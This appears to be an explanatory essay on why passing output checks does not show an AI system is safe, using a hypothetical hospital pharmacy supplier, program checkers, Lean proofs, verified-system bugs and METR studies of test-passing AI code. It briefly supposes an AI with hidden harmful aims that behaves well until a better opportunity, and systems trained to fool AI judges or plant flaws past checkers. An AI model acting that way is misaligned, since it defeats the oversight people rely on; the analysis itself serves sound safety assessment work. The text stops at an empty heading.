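# Why checking an AI system's outputs does not show that the system is safe

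## The argument that checking answers is enough

Most advanced AI systems today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. An automatic training process sets the weights, and engineers can read every one of them and still not know why the network gave one answer rather than another. Anyone deciding whether to rely on such a system therefore needs other evidence, and the most obvious source is its outputs. The argument is that if the outputs pass inspection, nobody needs to know how the system produced them.

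An *output* is what the system produces for use, such as an answer, a proof, a plan or a piece of code. A *specification* is the written requirements an output must meet to be accepted. The *checker* is the person, program or procedure that decides whether an output meets the specification. A *valid answer* is any output that meets it. There are usually many valid answers; for example, two programmers can write quite different code for the same job.

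According to this argument, nobody needs to understand an advanced AI system as long as someone can check its answers, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

### Two theses about explanation

The claim is a reply to a pessimistic view of what people can ever know about AI systems. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has spent years collecting results about what AI safety research cannot achieve. His paper *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) put forward two of them.

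He defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions of an intelligent system in a way that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. His example is a network that approves or refuses loans after weighing a hundred facts about the applicant. The bank could tell a rejected applicant the one or two facts that counted most. The applicant could understand that explanation, but it would be inaccurate, because the other facts also contributed and a decision based on the top two alone might have been different. If the bank instead handed over all hundred facts with the network's weights, the explanation would be accurate, but the applicant couldn't make sense of it.

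Yampolskiy supports the example with a counting argument from data compression. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. He encodes a decision, together with the data and the model behind it, as a number, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation that is both complete and shorter than the full record. He adds that a system could limit itself to decisions with short explanations, but would then sometimes miss the best decision. The counting is sound, but it shows only that some strings cannot be shortened, not that any actual system's decisions are among them. The argument also counts an explanation as complete only if it preserves every digit, and a pharmacist who asks why a program flagged a prescription does not want that much detail.

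Incomprehensibility means that no human can completely understand a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. Here Yampolskiy treats an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was correct. For example, a chess program could explain why it gave up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. Proofs can be arbitrarily long and difficult, so explanations can be too. If a network were rewritten as an enormous tree of "if" statements, people could read it but still not understand it. On The INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast's *Roman Yampolskiy* episode, he gave the practical example of a billion-page proof, which a person could verify with unlimited time but no one ever will.

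Neither thesis covers every AI system. Yampolskiy exempts narrow programs, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe, and has in mind a system far more intelligent than people that acts in new and unrestricted domains. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists both theses with the remark that they depend on equating explanation with proof. They are better read as arguments with strong assumptions than as theorems about the networks now in use. The argument that checking answers is enough can still accept both theses in full.

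### An unexplained answer can still pass a check

In the chess example, a player who checks every possible defence and finds that each ends in checkmate knows that the sacrifice was right, but has learned nothing about how the program found it.

Factoring shows the same thing more starkly. Suppose a program reports that 136,117,223,861 is 104,729 times 1,299,709. One multiplication is enough to check the report. Finding the factors takes far more work. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order reaches the smaller factor on the ten-thousandth attempt. The gap grows quickly with size. For a product of two 300-digit primes, long multiplication takes about 90,000 single-digit products, which a computer can do almost instantly, while trying the primes in order would take more than 10^296 attempts. Faster methods exist, but the known ones for ordinary computers still become far slower than multiplication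 as the numbers grow. The person doing the multiplication doesn't need to trust the program or know whether it used a deep theorem or a lucky guess.

Problems like this belong to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube. Strictly, the problems in NP are yes-or-no questions, and the checker receives a piece of evidence for a "yes", called a certificate. For the question "does this number have a factor between 1 and 200,000?", the factor itself is the certificate. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly. This conjecture, written P ≠ NP, is the formal version of the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one.

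The idea has supporters in current AI research. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei points out that a Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, and that a website like Instagram takes a team years to write, though any layperson can quickly see whether it works. He proposes that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If he is right, AI systems will improve fastest on tasks with good checks, which is also where the argument that checking answers is enough will look most convincing.

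Some evidence also suggests that being able to check an AI system's answers matters more to users than understanding how it works. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) examines when an AI system's explanations help a person make better decisions, and uses a maze as an illustration. If the system gives only an answer, the person must solve the maze to check it. If the system also draws the path, the person can trace it, catch the mistakes and solve only the mazes the system got wrong. The person and the system together can then do better than either alone, even when the system is the weaker of the two. Explanations usually list the features the model weighed most, which describes the process but doesn't let anyone verify the result. According to the user studies that *In Search of Verifiability* cites, such explanations help no more than the system's own confidence score.

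The reply is a serious one, but its examples do not generalise to every task. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, an online essay, argues that people get the intuition that checking is easier from thinking about problems in NP, which by definition have solutions that are easy to check. Wei himself lists exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet that can be proposed in a sentence would take years to test. Even his website example is only partly easy to check, since a layperson who clicks through the pages can see whether they load but not whether the site leaks passwords. Anyone who relies on the reply therefore has to show that the answers to the task at hand are easy to check, as they are in factoring.

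### What Yampolskiy answers

Yampolskiy raised this objection himself in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021). He allowed that someone might dismiss any single impossibility result and say that understanding is not so important "as long as the outcomes are good". He answered that the results add up, and that people who can neither understand a system nor predict it are at its mercy. The interviewer, Lucas Perry, pointed out that parents often give children simplified explanations and that the children of good parents do well. Yampolskiy agreed that people could live under such an arrangement, but said that they would have surrendered control. His reply leaves open that the outcomes might be fine, and he does not explain why a checked answer should worry anyone.

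In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) describes a regress in checking: a checker can make mistakes, so a second checker must check the first, and so on, and confidence rises towards certainty but never reaches it. This hardly matters for factoring, because several independent machines can repeat the multiplication until the remaining doubt is negligible. It matters more when the check is long or when the checker is one tired person. The paper also quotes an older and more serious warning from software engineering, that a program "proven correct" may still not do what its owner intended.

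In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy accepts that engineers can verify small, deterministic programs against their design, but says that nobody knows how to do this for software that keeps learning and rewriting itself. More effort might bring assurance to 99.9 per cent, he says, but a system making a billion decisions a second would still fail. Taken literally, that rate would mean a million failures every second, but he uses the number for effect, and most failures would not be disasters. He also worries that people will stop checking a system after it has been right for long enough. He adds that general systems have an "infinite test surface", and that a system which behaves well when its developers release it may later behave differently.

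He drew the contrast most plainly on another podcast, The Great Simplification, in September 2026. He said that a tool that schedules flights has predictable failure cases, and a tester can make sure that no flight departs after the date the traveller needs to arrive. But nobody can list in advance what to test for in a system that invents new physics. In his view, guarantees about such a system would require knowing how it arrives at its decisions.

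These replies address different issues. The regress of checkers is a reason to doubt that an output meets its specification. The warning about "proven correct" programs applies even if it does, because meeting the specification may not be enough. The endless test surface concerns outputs that nobody has seen yet, and the change of mind concerns the system's goals. Yampolskiy rarely signals when he moves from one issue to another, and neither do the people he is answering, because the claim "the answers check out, so the system is safe" combines all four.

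### The hospital and the four claims

An imaginary hospital uses pharmacy software that stores prescriptions, calculates doses and warns staff about drugs that should not be taken together. An AI system that nobody can explain writes the updates to this software. So far, 3,000 updates in a row have passed every automated test and a human review, and the supplier tells the hospital that the system is therefore safe.

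Each update is an output. The specification is the hospital's written list of requirements for it, and the checker is the set of tests together with the human reviewer. For almost any update there are many valid answers, where the factoring problem had only one. The supplier's "therefore" has to carry the hospital through four claims:

1. This output meets the specification. The update does what the written requirements ask.
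2. This output is harmless. Installing the update will not hurt patients or anyone else, whether or not the requirements mention the way it might.
3. Future outputs will be harmless. The same holds for update 3,001 and those after it.
4. The system has no harmful aims. Nothing the system is working towards would lead it to cause harm if it had the chance.

None of these claims guarantees the next. An update can satisfy every written requirement and still hurt someone if the requirements omit something, such as how the new dose display looks on the small screens that night nurses carry. A harmless update today does not rule out a harmful one next month. Harmless updates could also keep coming from a system with harmful aims if it never had an opportunity to cause harm or was waiting for a better one. Nor does a later claim guarantee an earlier one. An update can break the specification by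 printing a date in the wrong format and harm nobody, and a system with no harmful aims can get a dose wrong by mistake.

These problems don't show up in factoring. Two numbers on a page do nothing by themselves, so if they multiply to the right product, little risk of harm remains. Nobody needs to predict whether the program's next answer will be right either, because that answer will also be checked by multiplication. A careful supplier could try to defend the hospital's arrangement in the same way, by promising only that every future update will go through the same tests and review, rather than that the system is safe. That argument is much better because it no longer depends on the system's record or its aims. But it depends entirely on whether the check would catch a harmful update, and the hospital has no single test that can settle this as multiplication settles a factoring answer.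 The argument also holds only as long as the hospital keeps checking, and a run of 3,000 passes is the kind of record that tempts a busy hospital to review less.

An assessor can judge the supplier's statement in stages, starting with what a passed check establishes about a single update. Computer scientists' work on programs that check other programs' answers helps here. The assessor can then consider harms that the specification never mentions, followed by the possibility that an update's author is working against the checker. That possibility raises the questions of whether checking stays easy when someone has placed a flaw on purpose, which researchers disagree about, and what a system could do merely by choosing among valid answers. The next stage is to ask how much the assessor can infer from the 3,000 passes about later updates and the system's aims. The last is to ask which safety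 properties anyone can check on outputs at all, because the answer determines how much of the supplier's statement the hospital can accept.

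## What a passed check establishes about one output

The first of the supplier's four claims is that a single update meets its specification. Passing some kinds of check supports this claim more strongly than passing others, and the best kinds come from theoretical computer science.

### Program checkers

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, gave the standard definition. Suppose a program P is meant to solve some problem, and a user runs it on an input x and gets an answer. A program checker is a separate program that receives x and a whole number k, which sets how much certainty the user wants. The checker can make random choices, and it can run P again on x or on other inputs. It then reports "correct" or "buggy", and it must satisfy two conditions:

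1. If P gives the right answer on every input, the checker reports "correct" with probability at least 1 − 2^−k.
2. If P gives a wrong answer on x, the checker reports "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 2^−k.

These probabilities come only from the checker's own random choices, so they don't depend on which inputs are common or what mistakes P tends to make.

Neither condition covers a program that is right on x but wrong on some other input. In that case, the checker may report either verdict. So "correct" certifies P's answer on x but none of its other answers. "Buggy" means that P has a fault somewhere, though its answer on x may be right.

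Blum and Kannan also require the checker's work to grow more slowly than P's as inputs get larger. Otherwise a checker could solve the problem again with a second program, which might contain the same mistake.

One of their examples shows how much a checker can do without understanding P. Suppose P compares two networks and reports that they have different shapes. The checker secretly picks one of the two, shuffles the labels on its points, and runs P to see whether the result has the same shape as the first network. P passes if it answers "same" when the checker picked the first network and "different" when it picked the second. If the shapes differ, a correct P always passes. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no clue about which network the checker picked, so P fails about half the time. Repeating the test k times reduces the chance of missing the error to 2^−k.

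### Freivalds' test

Matrix multiplication has an even simpler check, which the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s. Suppose a program reports that C is the product of A and B, two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers). The checker picks a random vector r, a column of n numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If AB = C, the two results always match, so any mismatch proves that C is wrong.

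For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the program reports a matrix C that has 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the checker misses the error. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) but Cr is (22, 51), so the checker rejects C. Two of the four possible vectors expose the error.

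A wrong C passes one round of the check with probability at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one non-zero entry, say d in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr equals s + d·r_j, where r_j is the j-th number in r and s is the sum of the row's other terms. Since r_j is equally likely to be 0 or 1, entry i is equally likely to be s or s + d for any given s. These cannot both be zero, so the check fails at least half the time. With a fresh random vector each round, a wrong C passes 20 rounds with probability at most 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576.

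For n = 10,000, the ordinary method of multiplying A and B computes 100 million entries with 10,000 multiplications each, or 10^12 in all. One round of the test needs three matrix-vector products, at 10^8 multiplications each, so 20 rounds need 6 × 10^9, about 1/170 of the number needed to redo the multiplication. Strassen's faster method would need roughly 1.7 × 10^11 multiplications, still nearly 30 times as many as the check.

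The guarantee requires exact arithmetic, because a checker that allows for rounding errors will also accept small mistakes. It also requires that the program cannot predict r, since anyone who knew r could construct a wrong C that passes. If both conditions are met, the bound holds for every wrong C, including a carefully chosen one.

A wrong answer has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing 20 rounds, but the share of passed answers that are wrong also depends on how often the program errs. If a program were right only once in a million attempts, up to about half of the answers that passed 20 rounds would be wrong. Only 20 more rounds would reduce that share to about one in a million.

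### Certificates and proof kernels

Freivalds' test relies on the structure of multiplication. For other problems, a program can make checking easy by supplying evidence with its answer. Computer scientists call such a program a certifying algorithm.

Suppose a hospital has two refrigerators and a list of pairs of drugs that staff must keep apart. A program works out whether two refrigerators are enough. If they are, it outputs an arrangement, and a checker checks that each listed pair is separated. If they are not, it outputs a ring of an odd number of drugs, each of which clashes with the next. The drugs around the ring would have to alternate between refrigerators, but because their number is odd, the last would end up in the same refrigerator as the first, with which it clashes. Such a ring exists whenever no arrangement does, so a correct program can always output one or the other.

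For some problems, no known kind of evidence would always let a checker confirm a program's answer quickly. One example is the claim that no route through 200 towns is shorter than 3,000 kilometres. The claim that a shorter route exists is easy to check, because the program can output the route and the checker can add up its length.

The most general kind of certificate is a mathematical proof. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from fixed rules. The check is the same whether the author is a mathematician or an AI system. People who rely on the result need to trust the kernel, which is small enough for experts to inspect. The kernel could check even Yampolskiy's billion-page proof, given enough computing time, if someone wrote it in this form.

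In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of the company's Astra model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the same model, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. The model therefore produced both the arguments and the evidence for them. This does not weaken the check, because Lean's kernel rejects a bad proof regardless of who or what wrote it.

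After a Lean proof passes the check, a person still has to look at what it relies on and what it states. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a Lean file can add its own axioms, which are assumed rather than proved. An author can also leave a placeholder where part of a proof should be, and Lean will still accept everything that builds on the gap. Some shortcuts move part of the checking from the kernel to a much larger program. A simple command lists the axioms behind a theorem, but no command can show that the formal theorem is the one people meant. On Lean's public leaderboard, a program therefore verifies the solutions, while new problems go through careful review.

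### When the origin of a design does not matter

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialize in safety-critical systems, apply the same idea to engineering. They doubt that anyone can currently understand neural networks well enough to vouch for them directly, so they prefer to trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that engineers can vouch for. They argue that if an AI system proposes a plan, schedule, piece of code or physical design, the proposal's origin does not matter as long as it satisfies "traditionally engineered and assured verification tools".

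Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assured" when people have good reason to believe it will avoid certain harmful behaviours, or show them only very rarely, for example no more than once in a million uses. A test suite that another AI system has just written would not meet this standard. Their position therefore requires someone to justify confidence in the tool instead of in the AI system.

In a typical arrangement, a language model turns an informal description into a formal one, a verification tool analyses the result, and the model uses the tool's error report to try again until the tool accepts. This works well when the check is exact, but when the tool is imperfect, every retry gives a wrong design another chance to be accepted, and the process stops as soon as one is. An assessor should therefore ask how many attempts came before the pass.

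Bloomfield and Rushby themselves add two limits. First, an AI system may propose a design so original that the tool cannot analyse it properly. An aerodynamic simulator, for example, might fail on an aeroplane whose left and right sides differ. Second, some fields, such as strategy for real-world situations, have no reliable method of analysis. Another AI system can predict whether a proposed strategy will succeed, but accurate predictions on its training examples are little evidence that it will be accurate on new cases.

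### Exact checks, tests and judgement

The meaning of a pass depends on the task. Some tasks, such as factoring, matrix multiplication and formal proofs, have exact checks. For these, a pass means that the output meets the specification, barring a small, calculable chance of error or a fault in the checker.

Most software is tested instead, and a pass means that the program behaved correctly on the inputs somebody tried. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and a billion tests a second would take about 585 years to cover them. Random testing is much less effective here than in Freivalds' check, where a random vector exposes a single wrong entry in a matrix product at least half the time. If a dosing routine with two such inputs fails on a single pair, a random test has a 1 in 2^64 chance of finding the failure. Simulation results are also only as good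 as the model of the world behind them, which is why the lopsided aeroplane causes trouble.

The check on essays, plans, research arguments and many other outputs is somebody's judgement. A pass means that a reviewer found no fault serious enough to reject the output. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely. They also recall the 1989 Kegworth air crash. The pilots had already formed a mistaken picture of the aircraft, and they shut down the working engine although several instruments correctly showed that the fault was in the other one.

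First Proof, a mathematics challenge from February 2026, showed that a convincing argument can be wrong. Eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that the correctness of answers to these problems is hard to establish without expert review. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, AI systems that the organisers tried produced confident proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. After getting feedback from experts, OpenAI thought six of its own attempts were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. Newer models are much stronger, but readers who cannot follow a proof still have to rely on someone else to check it.

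The hospital's updates involve all of these kinds of checks. A few requirements may allow an exact check, for example that the update leaves every stored prescription unchanged. The automated tests cover only the doses that somebody thought to try. The human reviewer judges whether a warning is clear enough for a tired nurse. The supplier's word "passed" doesn't distinguish between these checks, so the hospital should ask which one each requirement went through.

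### The October 2026 mathematics release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, and the results in them have been checked in different ways. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. For the rest, readers depend on OpenAI's own checks and on whatever mathematicians have managed to read.

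OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 more, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts.

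*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) points out that the three withdrawn manuscripts all came from the group without Lean proofs. Three withdrawals are too few to prove that formal checking works. All three trace back to one sign error, and more than half of the results had no Lean proof, so a single error would more likely than not have landed among them anyway. The formal proofs deserve more trust because of how a kernel works. In Infobae's account, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks that some of the proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

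Even an exact check covers only the object checked. By September 2026, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is proved, but Lean's check does not show whether the argument in the paper is correct.

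Later that autumn, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. Nobody else can check the proof until the committee releases it.

### How often AI judges certify a wrong answer

Most outputs have no formal proof and experts are scarce, so developers increasingly use other AI systems as checkers. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, measured how reliable such checks can be. In their system, one AI model answers a question using web search, and another rewrites the answer as a series of small steps. Each step must be justified by a citation, a computation or a fact in the question. AI judges then check whether the justification accounts for everything that changed in the step. The system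 certifies an answer only if every step passes, and otherwise declines.

Saldivar and Slivinski ran this check on 185 expert-level questions, most of them mathematical. It certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key, a precision of 91.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 84.5 to 95.4). The first model alone was right on 83.8 per cent of all 185 questions, so the error rate among certified answers was roughly half as high. The system declined the other 80 questions, although the first model had answered 58 of them correctly, so failing this check is weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

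Answer keys also contain mistakes, and the paper gives a more favourable figure of 105 out of 105, which counts every mismatch as defensible. That figure is too generous, because the paper's panel of four AI judges consistently supported Theoria's answer in only two of the nine mismatches. The panel consistently supported the answer key in one and reached no stable verdict on the other six.

Of the first model's 30 wrong answers, 8 were certified, or about 27 per cent. A single round of Freivalds' test can miss up to 50 per cent of wrong answers, but the matrix checker can repeat the test with new random numbers, and each round halves the remaining risk whatever the error is. AI judges, however, can all miss the same error. When Saldivar and Slivinski accepted only answers that Theoria and two ordinary AI judges had all approved, precision rose to 97 per cent, but 2 of the 67 accepted answers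 were still wrong. Adding more votes from similar judges may never remove such errors.

The step-by-step format did not improve precision on ordinary questions. The two ordinary judges, which only gave each answer a confidence score, were right on 97 and 98 of their 105 most confident choices. The format did help judges catch errors that the researchers had planted. In 95 machine-written proofs with one planted error each, step-by-step judges caught 90 and an ordinary judge caught 79. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, of which the step-by-step judges caught 29 out of 32 and the ordinary judge caught 20. On arithmetic errors, both caught 19 out of 20. Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that none of these proofs came from a system trained to fool the judges, so the detection rates may not hold against such a system.

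The paper also identifies an error that its method cannot reliably catch. If "at most" in the question becomes "at least" at the start of the rewritten answer, every later step can be sound and the system can certify a correct answer to the wrong question.

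## What the specification leaves out, and side effects

To judge the supplier's second claim, that an update is harmless, an assessor has to look for what the specification omits. Omissions can do damage even when nobody intends harm, and deliberate defects add to the problem.

### Specifying a sort

Sorting a list of numbers is about the simplest programming task, yet people still tend to specify it badly at the first attempt. The obvious requirement is that the output is in order, meaning that no number is larger than the one after it. Given 5, 2, 9, 2, a program should output 2, 2, 5, 9. But a program that ignores its input and always outputs an empty list also meets this requirement, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order.

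A second requirement, that the output contains the same items as the input, rules out the empty list. It still needs careful wording. If it means only that every number in one list appears somewhere in the other, then 2, 5, 9 passes, although one of the 2s has gone. In a list of doses given to a patient, that would be a missing dose. The repair is to count. For an input x and an output y with n items, the two requirements become:

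- y_1 ≤ y_2 ≤ … ≤ y_n
- for every number v, v appears in y exactly as often as it appears in x

For any list of numbers, exactly one output meets both, so as a description of the output the specification is now complete.

A program could still produce the right list and then delete the file that held the input. Both requirements describe only the list. The deletion is a *side effect*, a change in the world that comes from producing or using an output and that the specification does not mention. The program could also take a week to finish, fill the disk with temporary copies or leave a confidential list in a folder that anyone can open.

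Some side effects can invalidate the check. A checker who opens the input file after the program has run will compare the output with whatever the program left there. A program that emptied the file and then output an empty list would pass, because the items match and the list is in order. The requirement therefore has to refer to the input as it was before the program started, and the checker has to keep a separate copy of it.

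An assessor can find the empty list by looking for the simplest output that meets the specification, and the missing 2 by slightly damaging a good output and checking whether it still passes. Neither method reveals the deleted file. To find that, the assessor has to ask what else the program could change while producing a perfect output.

### Frame conditions

A *frame condition* states what must not change. One example is "The program leaves the input file as it was." Another is the hospital's requirement that an update leave every stored prescription unchanged.

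The name comes from the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 while working out how a computer could reason about actions in formal logic. The description of an action must include what stays the same as well as what changes. With n actions and m facts, this could require up to m × n statements that a given action leaves a given fact unchanged. For 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that is up to 100,000 statements.

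Programmers can shorten the list by naming everything that a program may change and forbidding all other changes. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a routine must declare which existing objects in memory it may modify, and the verifier rejects the routine if it could modify any others. A sorting routine, for example, cannot alter a second list without declaring it.

The rule against "all other changes" covers only what the language can describe, which in Dafny means the objects in a program's memory. It does not cover running time, electricity use or the heat of the machine. No rule could forbid every change in the wider world, because every program takes time and uses power. Many changes outside the program are also intended. The hospital installs a new dose display because it wants nurses to act differently when they read it.

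Someone therefore has to decide which changes matter, and that person has to know the place where people will use the output. An extra half-second before a warning appears is harmless in the billing office but may not be in the emergency department. A programmer who has never watched a busy nurse dismiss a slow screen is unlikely to write a requirement about the delay.

### Bugs in formally verified systems

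Formal verification, in which a program checks a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, is the strictest check that software gets. It also shows clearly what a specification leaves out, because any failure that remains after a correct proof must come from something the proof did not cover. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for such failures in three research systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even when machines crash and networks lose messages. This is very hard to program correctly, which is why researchers had proved these systems correct.

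Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, tested the systems under simulated network and disk faults, and reported what they found to the developers. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A crash at the wrong moment destroys saved data |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool can accept an incorrect program |
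| Specification | 2 | A program can drop an important guarantee and still pass |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the environment the code ran in. Chapar's method assumed a reliable network, but its code sent messages in a way that allows the network to lose or repeat them. When an old message arrived again, the server applied it again and could overwrite newer data. Verdi sometimes erased its previous saved copy before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost both. Another Verdi failure arose in code generated from a verified function, because the proof covered what the function computes but not how much memory it needs. The function ran out of memory and crashed if a recovering server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

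The flaw in IronFleet's specification resembles the sorting example. When a client gets no reply, it sends its request again, and the server should carry out the request only once. Otherwise a single order for ten boxes of a drug could become an order for twenty. IronFleet detected repeated requests, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues switched this feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification.

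IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this. In their view, the consistency guarantee they had proved does not include protection against repeats, which the application running on top can provide. On that reading, the specification was right, but a user who expected the usual protection would have been wrong about what the proof covered. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT course notes on the paper, lists this kind of mismatch among the reasons verified systems have bugs, and adds that a specification can also guarantee too much.

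The study also contains good news for formal verification. During a project of more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols and found none, although mature systems without proofs have many. Three prototypes and 16 bugs are too few to support general percentages, and the team may have missed bugs elsewhere because it concentrated on source code and specifications. But all 16 bugs were in or around the code and text that join the verified part to everything else, typically a few hundred lines, so an assessor with limited time should start there.

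The seven-line change also suggests a way to test other specifications. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables pieces of a program and reruns the verifier. If the program still passes, the specification probably does not require the disabled piece. The hospital could similarly test an update it has already accepted by removing the allergy warning and rerunning the automated tests. If they all pass, then none of the 3,000 earlier passes is evidence that the warning worked.

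### Proofs of the wrong statement

Mathematicians who use Lean have a similar problem, because a proof can pass the kernel when the theorem is not the one they meant. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives an example in which the intended theorem is that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. The faulty version, named "primes_are_odd", states that if p is prime and p equals 4, then p is odd. Lean accepts the proof, which is correct, but the theorem applies to no number because no prime equals 4.

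Logicians call such a statement vacuous. The lecture's example is artificial, but one of the bugs in Chapar was a real check that could not fail. A sample photo-sharing program was supposed to confirm that anyone who could see a post could also see its photo. The programmer had typed "post" instead of "photo", so the program checked that the post was there, immediately after a line that had already established this.

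A formal statement can also go wrong by having too many conditions or too few. If an author claims a result for all odd primes but the formal theorem covers only those below 100, the theorem is true but proves less than claimed. A theorem with too few conditions can include cases where the formal definitions differ from the ordinary ones. Lean's mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, because it is convenient for every division to have a value. A Lean proof that 1/0 = 0 is therefore valid, even though division by zero is undefined in ordinary arithmetic.

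A reader can catch vacuous statements by looking for one example that meets all the conditions. The intended theorem has such an example, p = 3, but the faulty version has none. This test does not catch every error, because p = 3 also satisfies the version limited to primes below 100. Someone who has not seen the original can also translate the formal statement back into ordinary language, so that the reader can compare the translation with the original. This comparison depends on judgement, which the formal proof was meant to avoid, but judging one statement is far less work than judging a long proof.

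AI systems now write too many formal statements for anyone to read. Adam Mickiewicz University reports that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, translated about a million competition problems into Lean, and Goedel-Prover, another system, translated 1.64 million. Those statements were used for training, where a bad one mostly wastes effort. A mistake would do more harm in the single theorem that a hospital cites as proof that its dosing routine is safe.

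### Code that passes the tests and fails review

Ordinary software is tested rather than proved correct, and the difference between meeting the specification and being acceptable is large enough to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has measured it twice.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by running commands, editing files and using other programs. In 38 per cent of attempts, its code passed the tests that the projects' own programmers had written. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions in detail, including 4 that had passed. None was ready to use. The 4 that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, 3 of them had poor documentation, and 1 didn't properly do what was required. The reviewers estimated that a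 person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed. Four submissions is a very small sample, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects themselves.

The later comparison was larger and had better judges. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. The changes addressed problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks graded by automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each change. They approved only 68 per cent of the human-written changes, so METR divided every approval rate by 68 per cent to adjust for their strictness.

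After that adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. It does not claim that the models are incapable of better work, since they had one attempt each and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their changes after review. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

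The reasons for rejection matter more to a safety assessor than how many changes were rejected. Many of the rejected changes broke a project's conventions or were needlessly long, which makes later maintenance harder but does no immediate damage. Others failed to solve the problem, or solved it but broke something else in the project. The changes that broke something else had still passed every test, because no test covered that side effect.

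Tests may also reject a solution that works as well as the expected one, because programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains. But when METR's maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems. A hospital that keeps adding requirements will eventually reject good updates, and it may still miss bad ones.

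### The Hugging Face breach

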